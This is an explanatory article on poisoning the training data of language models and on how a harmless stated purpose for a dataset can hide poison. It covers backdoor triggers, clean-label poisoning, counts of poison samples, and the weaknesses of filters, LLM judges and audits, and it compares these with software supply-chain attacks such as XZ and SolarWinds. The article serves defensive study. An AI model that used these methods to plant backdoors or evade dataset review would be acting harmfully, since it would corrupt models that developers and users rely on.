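# How a harmless stated purpose can hide poisoned training data

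## Training data, poisoning and who checks a dataset

Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker can do this without touching the model, by getting altered examples into a dataset that somebody else will use and past whatever checks that person runs. Datasets usually come with a stated purpose, such as teaching a model arithmetic or politeness, which may appear on a documentation page, in a covering message or in the data itself. The supplier, who may be the attacker, writes this statement, and it shapes what reviewers expect and look for.

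### Where training data comes from

Developers build a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, mostly prompts paired with the answers they want, and it learns to respond as an assistant. They often then train it further using comparisons of better and worse answers or automatic scores.

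Few developers publish everything that goes into these stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does so for its Olmo models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, and about 76% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Simple rules about length, language, repetition and spam cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, from which the team drew the final mix. The fine-tuning set for the chat version is much smaller, at about 2.15 million prompts. Many of the prompts came from other groups' published collections, and other companies' models wrote many of the answers. The team replaced answers from the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

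Commercial developers disclose less, but they list much the same sources. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic listed public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that models generate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its template for training-data summaries, providers are to describe their public datasets, private datasets and data scraped from the web. Companies also pay outside contractors to write examples, and public hubs such as Hugging Face let users upload datasets for others to download.

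Each of these routes lets strangers' work into the model, and a check made at one point may no longer hold further along. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how this happens with large image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses. The curator looks at the images once, when compiling the list. If a website's registration later lapses, whoever buys the domain name controls what later downloaders receive from that site. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular collections. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted integrity checks, which confirm that a downloaded file is the one the curator saw.

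In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report one from 2025, in which a security researcher working alone planted a hidden weakness in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories used to train it.

### Backdoors and triggers

An attacker can use poisoned training data to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Suppose a company fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 10,000 questions and answers about food, and a contributor slips in 200 examples in which the question mentions Tuesday and the answer recommends pancakes. The trained assistant may then recommend pancakes whenever the trigger, "Tuesday", comes up, and answer other questions normally.

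Poisoning does not need a trigger. The contributor could have made the assistant always praise pancakes, but the first few people to try it would have noticed. Poisoning that does use a trigger, called a backdoor, is harder to find by using the model, because a tester who never mentions Tuesday sees an ordinary cooking assistant.

The 200 examples are also hard to find by reading them, because pancakes are a reasonable thing to eat on a Tuesday and each answer is fine on its own. Researchers call it clean-label poisoning when every altered example keeps a correct-looking answer. An example-level check, which judges each item separately, would miss them, but a dataset-level check, which looks for patterns across many items, might reveal that Tuesdays and pancakes occur together far too often.

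### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, so larger datasets seemed safer: an attacker who could forge 0.1% of a small collection would find it much harder to forge 0.1% of several trillion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) by pretraining 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens, and the team also tried half and double the usual amount for the two smaller sizes. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team ran every configuration three times.

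The planted behaviour was crude: the model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team measured this as a rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable a stretch of text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was far above 50 in models of every size, although the largest had processed more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

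The same team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They point out that an attacker might join the contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

Popular accounts of these results tend to leave out their limits. Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. When they kept training one set of poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, wrote in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

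Two studies from 2026 differ on whether poisoning survives later training better in larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complex behaviour, mostly by poisoning 0.1% of the data rather than a small fixed number of examples. The behaviour survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and did so more strongly in the larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect as models grew. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion. The poison in that study was a slant in favour of one named thing over another, delivered through public web discussions. The two studies planted different kinds of behaviour in different ways, so both may be right.

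The number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not always stay constant as a fine-tuning dataset grows. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, which suggests that the share mattered for their attack and the count did not. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the result also depended on the amount of clean data, and when the size of the set was held fixed, the planted behaviour became more frequent and then less frequent as the poisoned share rose. It is safest for a reviewer to assume that even a tiny share of bad data could do harm. The evidence does not support treating 250, or any other number, as a threshold below which a dataset is clean.

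### The checks

The oldest check is to have a person read a sample, which can easily miss a small amount of poison. If a fraction *p* of the items is bad and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a collection the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix contained 250 poisoned documents, someone who read a million documents at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one of them. Banerjee and Aarne make the general point that as datasets grow, sampling and manual inspection become less likely to find so small an amount of poison.

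Fine-tuning sets are easier for a person to check. If 250 of 52,000 examples are bad, a reviewer who reads 200 has about a 62% chance of seeing at least one. But the reviewer must also recognise it as bad, and in the pancake case nothing in the text would show that it was.

Keyword and statistical filters check the whole dataset with little compute. The Olmo 3 team filtered its web data using blocklists of web addresses, lists of spam phrases and limits on symbols and repetition. From its fine-tuning data it removed, among other things, examples with unclear licences, incomplete reasoning or mentions of other model developers. The team designed these filters mainly to improve quality and avoid legal problems, and a well-written poisoned document can pass all of them.

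Draganov and colleagues tested a filter aimed at poisoning. It compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset, then flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect one. They adjusted it until it flagged 5% of the examples in a separate public dataset. That 5% is a false-alarm rate, the share of good items that a check flags. The detection rate is the share of bad items that it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because a filter that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every good item.

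When poisoned examples are rare, even a good filter can leave a reviewer with a lot of work. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned examples and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the dataset again holds 250 poisoned examples among 52,000. The filter flags 225 of the poisoned examples and nearly 2,600 good ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. At pretraining scale, the same false-alarm rate would discard more than 190 million harmless documents. Developers may accept that loss, since they discard most of the crawl anyway, but nobody will read all the flagged documents to find out whether an attack took place.

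An LLM judge is a language model that rates or filters data in place of a human reader. Unlike a keyword list, it can take account of meaning, and it can process far more text than a person can. In one version that Draganov and colleagues tried, the judge went through 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched them. In another, the researchers told the judge exactly what the attack was and its goal, which no real reviewer could count on knowing. The two versions show how much a judge depends on its instructions, and in practice a person has to choose those instructions.

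The last check is a post-training audit, which tests the finished model for unwanted behaviour instead of inspecting its data. Banerjee and Aarne divide such audits into black-box tests, which probe the model's answers, and white-box tests, which search its internal numbers for signs of tampering. Draganov and colleagues used black-box methods, including an automated tool called Petri, in which one language model questions the suspect model over several steps and another examines the conversation. The Olmo 3 team used a simpler method, which it called "vibe tests", putting a set of handwritten questions to its candidate models to judge their general behaviour.

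An audit of the trained model can catch poisoning that every data check missed, because it does not depend on how innocent the examples looked. However, it happens after the developer has already paid for the training run. An auditor who does not know the trigger must also either find it by luck or detect some trace of the planted behaviour without it.

### Where the stated purpose enters

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a standard document describing it, modeled on the sheets that give an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. The paper lists questions for a dataset's creators about its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The first question is "For what purpose was the dataset created?"

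Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to address honest mistakes. They wanted to stop developers from using datasets for unsuitable tasks and to reveal hidden biases. It is fair to assume truthful creators for that purpose, and they stated the assumption openly, saying that creators "must be as transparent and forthcoming as possible" for the sheets to be useful. They also wrote that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". The analogy with electronics is weakest here, because an engineer can check a capacitor's datasheet by measuring the capacitor, but no instrument can measure what a dataset is for.

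Similar documents have since spread. Model cards, which do for models what datasheets do for datasets, are in use on Hugging Face, as *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes, and datasets on the hub have dataset cards. The uploader writes the card, and nobody has to verify it before other people download the data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that the datasheet standard already covers some security-relevant information and recommends adding a few security questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and would require a datasheet for every training dataset admitted to a registry. Such a rule ensures that each dataset in the registry has a description, but an attacker could still write a false one.

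The description can then influence each of the checks. A human reader who believes that a dataset teaches politeness will pass over an oddly effusive answer. Someone setting up a word-frequency filter may naturally choose a reference dataset with the same apparent purpose. An LLM judge may receive the dataset card along with the examples, or instructions from someone who has read it. Auditors have limited time and may spend it on the behaviour the data was supposed to change. Relying on the description in these ways isn't careless, because reviewers would struggle to tell defects from intended features without some idea of what the dataset is for.

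Draganov and colleagues built a dataset from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 prompts with answers, by having a language model write new answers that were as short as possible. The new answer to a prompt asking what an API is reads "A software intermediary." Anyone skimming the dataset would conclude that it was meant to make a chatbot brief. That is an ordinary goal, and the Olmo 3 team trained its own chat models to answer concisely. A reviewer could also attribute any curt answer or missing context to that goal. The dataset does teach brevity, but in one version the researchers had also instructed the model writing the answers to favour the United Kingdom, and had then filtered out every example in which they could detect that bias.

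## False, incomplete and sincere purposes

The brevity dataset does teach brevity, so a reviewer who checked only whether it served its stated purpose would have learned nothing about the bias. The stated purpose of a harmful dataset can be false, incomplete or sincere.

A stated purpose is false when the data does not serve it. For example, an uploader might describe a collection as chemistry homework when the answers are useless as chemistry and exist only to plant a backdoor. The purpose is incomplete when the data serves it but the supplier leaves out a second aim, as with the brevity dataset. It is sincere when the supplier has no other aim and does not intend the harm. A cover purpose is a false or incomplete purpose that hides a harmful aim, so a sincere purpose is not one, however much damage the data does.

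A reviewer can often expose a false purpose by checking whether the data suits its stated use. This check cannot distinguish an incomplete purpose from a sincere one, because in both cases the data does what the supplier says. They differ in what the supplier knew and wanted, which may not be detectable in the data.

### Harm that nobody intended

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on ordinary data can weaken this safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on common instruction datasets, including Alpaca. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the responses were. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and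 from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might make them less cautious. They worried that a company might, for example, build a tutor for high-school students, trust the original model's safety and never test it again.

Researchers have since found the same effect with other kinds of data. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in two models, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks on audio models from single digits to as much as 87%, although the researchers had specially selected the recordings that produced the 87% figure.

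In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the worst training examples usually reduced the damage to a model's safety training but never came close to preventing it. They were testing an argument by some earlier researchers that a few unusual examples cause the damage, in which case a reviewer could try to find and remove them. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6% to about 75%. They then used two published methods to pick the 100 examples that should have interfered least with safety training, and the share was still above 52% in every version of the model they tried.

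The training method made a bigger difference than the choice of examples. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, 100 examples left the share of unsafe answers at 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, it reached 44.8%. Adding ten examples of refusals after the 100-example training run repaired the damage, bringing the share down to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harmful requests and had lost only the connection between recognising them and refusing. They tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the largest models are as fragile.

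This makes it hard to call a dataset safe or unsafe without specifying how a model will be trained on it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, therefore recommends that evaluators repeat the fine-tuning several times and vary the settings before judging a model's safety.

Because harmless data can weaken a model, the data may not reveal the supplier's aim. Qi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who knew of this effect could look for harmless datasets that cause it. Suppose one person uploads 100 Alpaca examples to help others build a chatbot, and another uploads the identical file with the same stated purpose, but also hoping to weaken their models. The stated purpose is sincere in the first case and incomplete in the second, but a reviewer couldn't tell which is which by inspecting the file. The harm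 wouldn't reveal the uploader's aim either, because examples chosen at random also cause it.

Most cases will be less extreme, and the data may contain clues. A strong pattern that the stated purpose does not need, such as pancakes on Tuesdays, is a reason for suspicion. But datasets from honest suppliers contain accidental patterns too, particularly when a single language model wrote all the answers, because they share its habits. A reviewer who only has to decide whether to train on the data can leave the question of intent open, because the pattern harms the model either way. Intent matters more when the reviewer is deciding whether to trust the supplier's other datasets.

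### Label, provenance and intent

Reviewers may treat evidence about something else, such as whether the labels are correct, as evidence about a dataset's purpose. A label is the answer attached to a single example, and every label can be correct in a dataset with a hidden aim, as in clean-label poisoning.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and what they did to it. A card for the brevity dataset could truthfully have listed Alpaca as the source of the prompts and a language model as the source of the answers. Only a record that also included the model's instructions would have revealed the bias. Provenance can therefore expose an incomplete purpose only if it covers the step that introduced the second aim.

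Intent is what a person wants the data to do. When several people handle a dataset, they may have different intents, and the person who writes the dataset card may not know all of them.

### Poison that declares itself

Some suppliers openly state the harm they hope to do. Poison Fountain, a web service launched around the start of 2026, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can redirect AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to its output. The technology site Futurism quoted a statement from the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

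Poison Fountain seems to need its own category because its stated purpose is hostile, yet neither false nor incomplete, and the harm is intended. But only people who read the announcement know this. A crawler receives what looks like technical documentation or a source file, with no warning attached. A developer who later finds the file in a training set is in much the same position as if the supplier had deceived them.

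For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the service. Three of the researchers checked 322 of them for invented programming functions, misuse of real ones, false facts and broken logic, and found at least one such defect in 68%. One sports report read smoothly but named a baseball team that does not exist.

Published filters did little to remove the faulty code. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the filtering procedure for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, and 93.6% of it survived, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of defective files among the code files that the researchers had checked by hand. For text, between 0.1% and 50.8% survived, depending on the filtering procedure. A rule about how many words contain letters caused most of the removals, and it removed genuine technical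 documentation even more often. The filters were responding to format, so a low survival rate doesn't show that they detected the errors.

Zhang and colleagues trained no models on this material, so they could not say how much damage it does. If it does work, others besides AI companies may suffer. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage".

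Openness does let reviewers look up the source. Zhang and colleagues followed addresses posted on Reddit and found 14 Poison Fountain documents that Common Crawl had stored in the first half of 2026. Comparing pages with known samples would not have worked, because the service generates new content for every request. The researchers recommend that developers use such public disclosures to help detect poisoned data, since this method does not depend on what the content looks like.

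The same study includes Nepenthes, a borderline case of poisoning. This tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time and computing resources. Zhang and colleagues found one of its pages in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. If the tool's operator wanted only to waste a crawler's time, the nonsense in FineWeb is a by-product, not data poisoning. The page would look the same if the operator had meant to damage a model.

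### Text altered to prevent training

Other people alter data to protect it. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for owners who want people to read their text but do not want anyone to train a model on it. The system rewrites the questions in a dataset so that they keep their meaning and read naturally, but leaves the answers unchanged. A model fine-tuned on the altered dataset performs worse.

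The loss of accuracy can be large. The model Qwen3-8B answered 91.9% of test questions correctly after fine-tuning on the original version of a set of school science questions, but only 37.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten version. It had scored 78.7% without any fine-tuning. The protection was much weaker on competition mathematics, where the score fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%.

Zhao and colleagues call the owner the defender and the unauthorised trainer the attacker. They distinguish their method from data poisoning by its motive, since poisoners exploit a model's sensitivity to its training data for malicious purposes, while owners do so to protect what is theirs. This distinction is of little use to someone inspecting the data, because both groups change training data to make a model turn out the way they want, though it may well matter in law or ethics. If data poisoning requires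 an attacker, whether TextCloak counts as poisoning depends on which party is considered the attacker.

TextCloak also shows how a dataset can have more than one purpose. Suppose a teacher publishes the rewritten questions and says they are for students. This is true, because students can still use them, but incomplete, because the teacher also wants them to fail as training data. Then somebody else copies the questions in good faith and uploads them as science practice for chatbots. The new description is sincere but wrong about what the data will do, and the unchanged data causes the same harm. Reviewers checking whether a purpose is honest need to ask about everyone who handled the data, including people who never wrote a description of it.

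### Why a fitting purpose could help an attacker

The worry about cover purposes rests on a short argument:

1. Reviewers judge data by comparing it with what they expect to see.
2. The stated purpose sets that expectation.
3. Reviewers look less closely at content that fits the expectation.
4. Therefore, a stated purpose that fits the poisoned content lowers the chance that reviewers will find the poison.

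Reviewing data seems to require comparing it with some expectation, but the stated purpose is only one possible source of that expectation. The filters that Zhang and colleagues tested applied fixed rules about format and did not use any description of the data. A web page in a pretraining crawl usually comes with no statement of its purpose as training data, so a reviewer has little to believe or disbelieve.

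Even in fine-tuning, where descriptions are common, a check may judge the data against something other than its stated purpose. Qi and colleagues ran several moderation tools on 100 openly harmful training examples. OpenAI's tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, which had a policy on prohibited uses to compare them with, gave all 100 the worst score. The researchers also wrote ten conversations that contained no harmful content but trained a model to put obedience first. Neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, yet the models fine-tuned on them obeyed most of the harmful instructions in the test. The conversations complied with the content policy, so they needed no stated purpose to pass. The argument that a harmless stated purpose can hide poisoned data is therefore strongest for people and LLM judges who know that purpose and rely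 on it.

Studying datasets cannot establish that reviewers look less closely at content that fits its stated purpose, because that claim is about reviewers' judgement. Testing it properly means showing reviewers the same content under different descriptions and comparing what they catch.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that a closer look would have found the poison. With Poison Fountain, it probably would have. The three human readers, working from a list of four kinds of error, agreed almost perfectly about which documents were defective, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The choice of reader still mattered, because six language models with the same list scored only 0.16 to 0.57 when Zhang and colleagues compared them with the humans.

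Inspecting the data more closely might not help much with TextCloak. Zhao and colleagues had three people and three language models compare rewritten questions with the originals and rate them for signs of manipulation. On a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 means no noticeable sign, the rewritten questions averaged 2.82 and untouched ones 2.92. The random Alpaca examples contained no poison to find, and the harm appeared only after training.

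The earlier sampling formula can be extended to include the probability *r* that a reviewer recognises a bad item. The chance of catching at least one is then 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, where *p* is again the bad share and *n* the number of items read. With 250 poisoned examples among 52,000, a reviewer who reads 200 and recognises half of the poisoned ones they see has about a 38% chance of catching at least one. If a reassuring description reduces recognition to one in ten, the chance drops to about 9%. These recognition rates are invented for illustration. If recognition is already close to zero without a cover purpose, as it may be with TextCloak, adding one can do little to reduce it further.

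### A purpose is also a test

A stated purpose can also work against an attacker. A paragraph about an election is easy to spot in a dataset described as arithmetic practice, but it might look normal in a mixed collection with no description. In the example above, a description that increased recognition from one in ten to one half would raise the chance of detection from 9% to 38%. A reviewer who ignored stated purposes would lose this advantage.

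This objection limits the argument to poison that fits its description, but does not defeat the argument. The supplier writes the description and knows what is in the data, so an attacker can avoid an obvious contradiction and has every reason to. Some harmful data, like the brevity dataset, does not visibly contradict its description. A contradiction is also weaker evidence of bad intent than it may appear, because honest suppliers write careless descriptions or forget to update them when they add material.

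The test is more useful when the stated purpose is specific. "Arithmetic practice for ten-year-olds" excludes nearly everything, so it is somewhat reassuring when a thorough reviewer finds no mismatch. "General instructions for a chatbot" excludes very little, so poisoned content is less likely to contradict it and finding no mismatch is less reassuring.

Reviewers can reasonably ask a supplier to specify which topics the data covers, how long the answers should be and what should never appear. They can then check each reply against the whole dataset. The brevity dataset would have passed a check on answer length despite its bias.

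## Software attacks hidden in legitimate work

Few attacks on real training datasets have been discovered, but software developers have been finding harmful code inside useful work for years, and their investigations show in detail what reviewers missed. These cases involve programs, so any conclusions about reviewing datasets are inferences.

Most programs include code that strangers wrote. An open-source project publishes its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. The project's maintainers publish releases, which other developers build into their own programs, usually without reading them. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, with a short message explaining what it is for. The maintainers decide whether to accept it, and an accepted change is called a commit. Software reviewers, like reviewers of training data, therefore work from a purpose stated by the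 supplier.

### Test files in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained for many years as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how a newcomer gained control of its releases. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. From April 2022 other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fakes, complained about delays and pressed Collin to hand the project to someone else. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first release.

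In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, that would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux systems without logging in. Most of the harmful code was inside files that Jia Tan had added to the project's test folder. A compression tool has to cope with damaged and unusual files, so its developers keep samples to test it on, and these look like random bytes to a human reader. A note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of the files by hand, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". Cox thinks Jia Tan took advantage of this to add files that nobody would review carefully.

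The rest of the attack was a script that activated the hidden code. Jia Tan put it only in the release that users download, so no one reading the repository would have seen it. Someone who compared the two would have found an extra file in the release, but maintainers' tools routinely add several harmless files of the same type when a release is made. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's statement on the project's website, the planted test files do no harm without the script.

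Accounts differ on whether those files were ever tests. Andres Freund, the developer who discovered the backdoor, wrote that the project did not use them for any tests in the first affected release. But in his later review of Jia Tan's commits for Tukaani, Collin wrote that the project's test script automatically tries to decompress every file in the folder. If Collin is right, the stated purpose was incomplete rather than false, as with the brevity dataset.

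Jia Tan also had a ready explanation for changing the files. The backdoor caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory, and Jia Tan fixed this by replacing two of the test files. In the message with the change, Jia Tan wrote that the originals had depended on random numbers from one machine and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce, an improvement developers normally welcome. Collin noted that on another occasion one of his remarks had given Jia Tan "a good excuse" to update part of the backdoor.

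Freund found the backdoor by accident. As he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processing power on his system and errors from a memory-checking tool. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ's code and at first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, but then found that the original release was the source. He published a warning on 29 March 2024, when the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

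Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one and marked the great majority as fine. Removing the malicious files from the project's history would have required dropping eight commits. A reviewer who judged Jia Tan by a random sample of their work would probably have concluded that the work was good, which was true of most of it.

### A requested feature in event-stream

JavaScript developers share code through npm, a public registry of packages. The event-stream package helps programs handle data that arrives piece by piece, and in 2018 at least 3,931 other packages depended on it. In 2015 its author, Dominic Tarr, had told a user that he would welcome a contribution adding a particular function. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports that three years later, one account published a small, harmless package that provided the function. Another account, right9ctrl,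 offered to help Tarr add it to event-stream, and Tarr gave this person permission to publish new versions.

Tarr wrote in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that "it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". He no longer used the package and earned nothing from it. He had also shared publishing rights with other people before, which he described as common practice among npm developers.

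The new maintainer, right9ctrl, began with a few harmless improvements. On 9 September they released a version of event-stream that relied on the small package. According to Snyk's timeline, anyone who inspected the package that day would have found nothing wrong. The harmful version of the package appeared on 5 October, and new installations of event-stream then fetched it automatically. By then right9ctrl had also published a newer version of event-stream without the package, so a reviewer who looked only at the latest code would have missed the connection.

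The package matched its stated purpose, which was to supply a function that somebody had asked for. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the harmful code read encrypted data from a file disguised as sample data for tests. Jia Tan would later use test files as cover too. The code was designed to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and had no effect unless Copay's developers were building their app. Everyone else could run it and see nothing unusual, as with a backdoored model until its trigger appears.

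On 29 October the developer Jayden Seric reported an odd warning from another tool that depended on event-stream. The warning was about code that used an outdated encryption function, which had no obvious place in that tool. It took until 20 November for another developer to suspect an attack, and npm removed the harmful packages on 26 November. Snyk puts the number of downloads at 8 million and thinks the attack would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

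As with the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied, what users received could change after somebody had approved it.

### Signed updates from SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers broke into the company and added a backdoor to Orion during the build, the step that turns source code into the finished program. Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020) reproduces a securities filing in which the company said the backdoor "was not present in the source code repository". Reviewing the source code would therefore not have revealed it.

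Customers saw routine updates on SolarWinds' own website. The updates carried the company's digital signature, which confirms who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature was valid because SolarWinds had signed the files without knowing they contained a backdoor. The updates were for Orion, a network monitor, which has good reasons to send and receive data. The attackers disguised the backdoor's messages as Orion's ordinary reports to SolarWinds, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

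SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019 and an apparent practice run to October. Customers received altered updates between March and June 2020. Customers twice reported problems that SolarWinds now thinks may have been related to the attack. It investigated one of them with the customer and two security companies, but nobody found the backdoor. These specialists had a specific reason to be suspicious, so inattention doesn't explain why they missed it.

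FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found it through an unrelated clue. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that in late November 2020 an alert showed an employee's account registering a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered one. They pursued almost every other lead before turning to their SolarWinds server and converting the program back into readable code. According to The Record, they examined 4,000 program files and millions of lines of code. They informed SolarWinds on 12 December.

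FireEye eventually found this backdoor by reading code, but only after thousands of hours of other work to identify which program to examine. Mandia said there was no "magical wand" for finding backdoors in trusted software.

SolarWinds fits the argument about cover purposes less well than the other cases, because nobody had to believe a misleading description of a change. The source code was clean and the signature was valid, but neither established whether the finished program was safe. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), the company's chief executive called signing practices "inadequate" and promised checks that finished releases match their source code. Dataset reviewers could make a similar mistake by inspecting the original files and then training on a processed copy.

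### False fixes for the Linux kernel

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested reviewers by sending flawed patches, presented as fixes, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits". They sent five patches in all from two accounts with invented identities, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Unlike the XZ test files, the patches were ordinary code that any maintainer could read. Their stated purpose made small changes look like the routine repairs that maintainers see all the time.

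The Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, later reviewed everything the university had submitted. It concluded that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, TechRadar reported in *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

That result is reassuring about the kernel, but it doesn't measure how often maintainers detect planted flaws. Maintainers can reject or ignore a patch without noticing its flaw, and the researchers had planned to stop any bug from being merged. The sample of five patches was also tiny. Even if all five had been flawed and maintainers had spotted every flaw, reviewers who catch only 55% of flaws would do that well one time in twenty. The study also could not show whether calling the code a fix made any difference, because nobody submitted the same code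 under a different description. Later experiments on code reviewers have made that comparison.

The maintainers did not know they were taking part in research, and many kernel developers were angry when they found out. According to Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*, the main complaints were that the project seemed to have had little outside oversight, wasted developers' time and might have put the kernel's security at risk. The Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose all the flawed patches and withdraw their paper. The researchers apologised, and in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) the university called the project "inappropriately designed". It accepted the Technical Advisory Board's findings except for one omission, the email address of a visiting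 student who had also sent patches. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the board's recommendations included an internal review process for patches and a best-practice guide that it would write with researchers.

The dispute escalated in April 2021 over different patches, which came from a separate project meant to detect bugs automatically, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, thought they were another deception. He asked other developers to stop accepting the university's patches and planned to undo those they had already accepted. On 22 April the board said that the recent patches appeared to have been submitted in good faith.

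Knowing about the earlier deception had made poor but honest work look malicious. The university had sent nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*, and developers now had to recheck its contributions. A reviewer who catches a dataset supplier hiding something would also have to recheck everything else from that supplier, and might be just as likely to misread honest mistakes as malicious.

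### Stolen accounts in 2026

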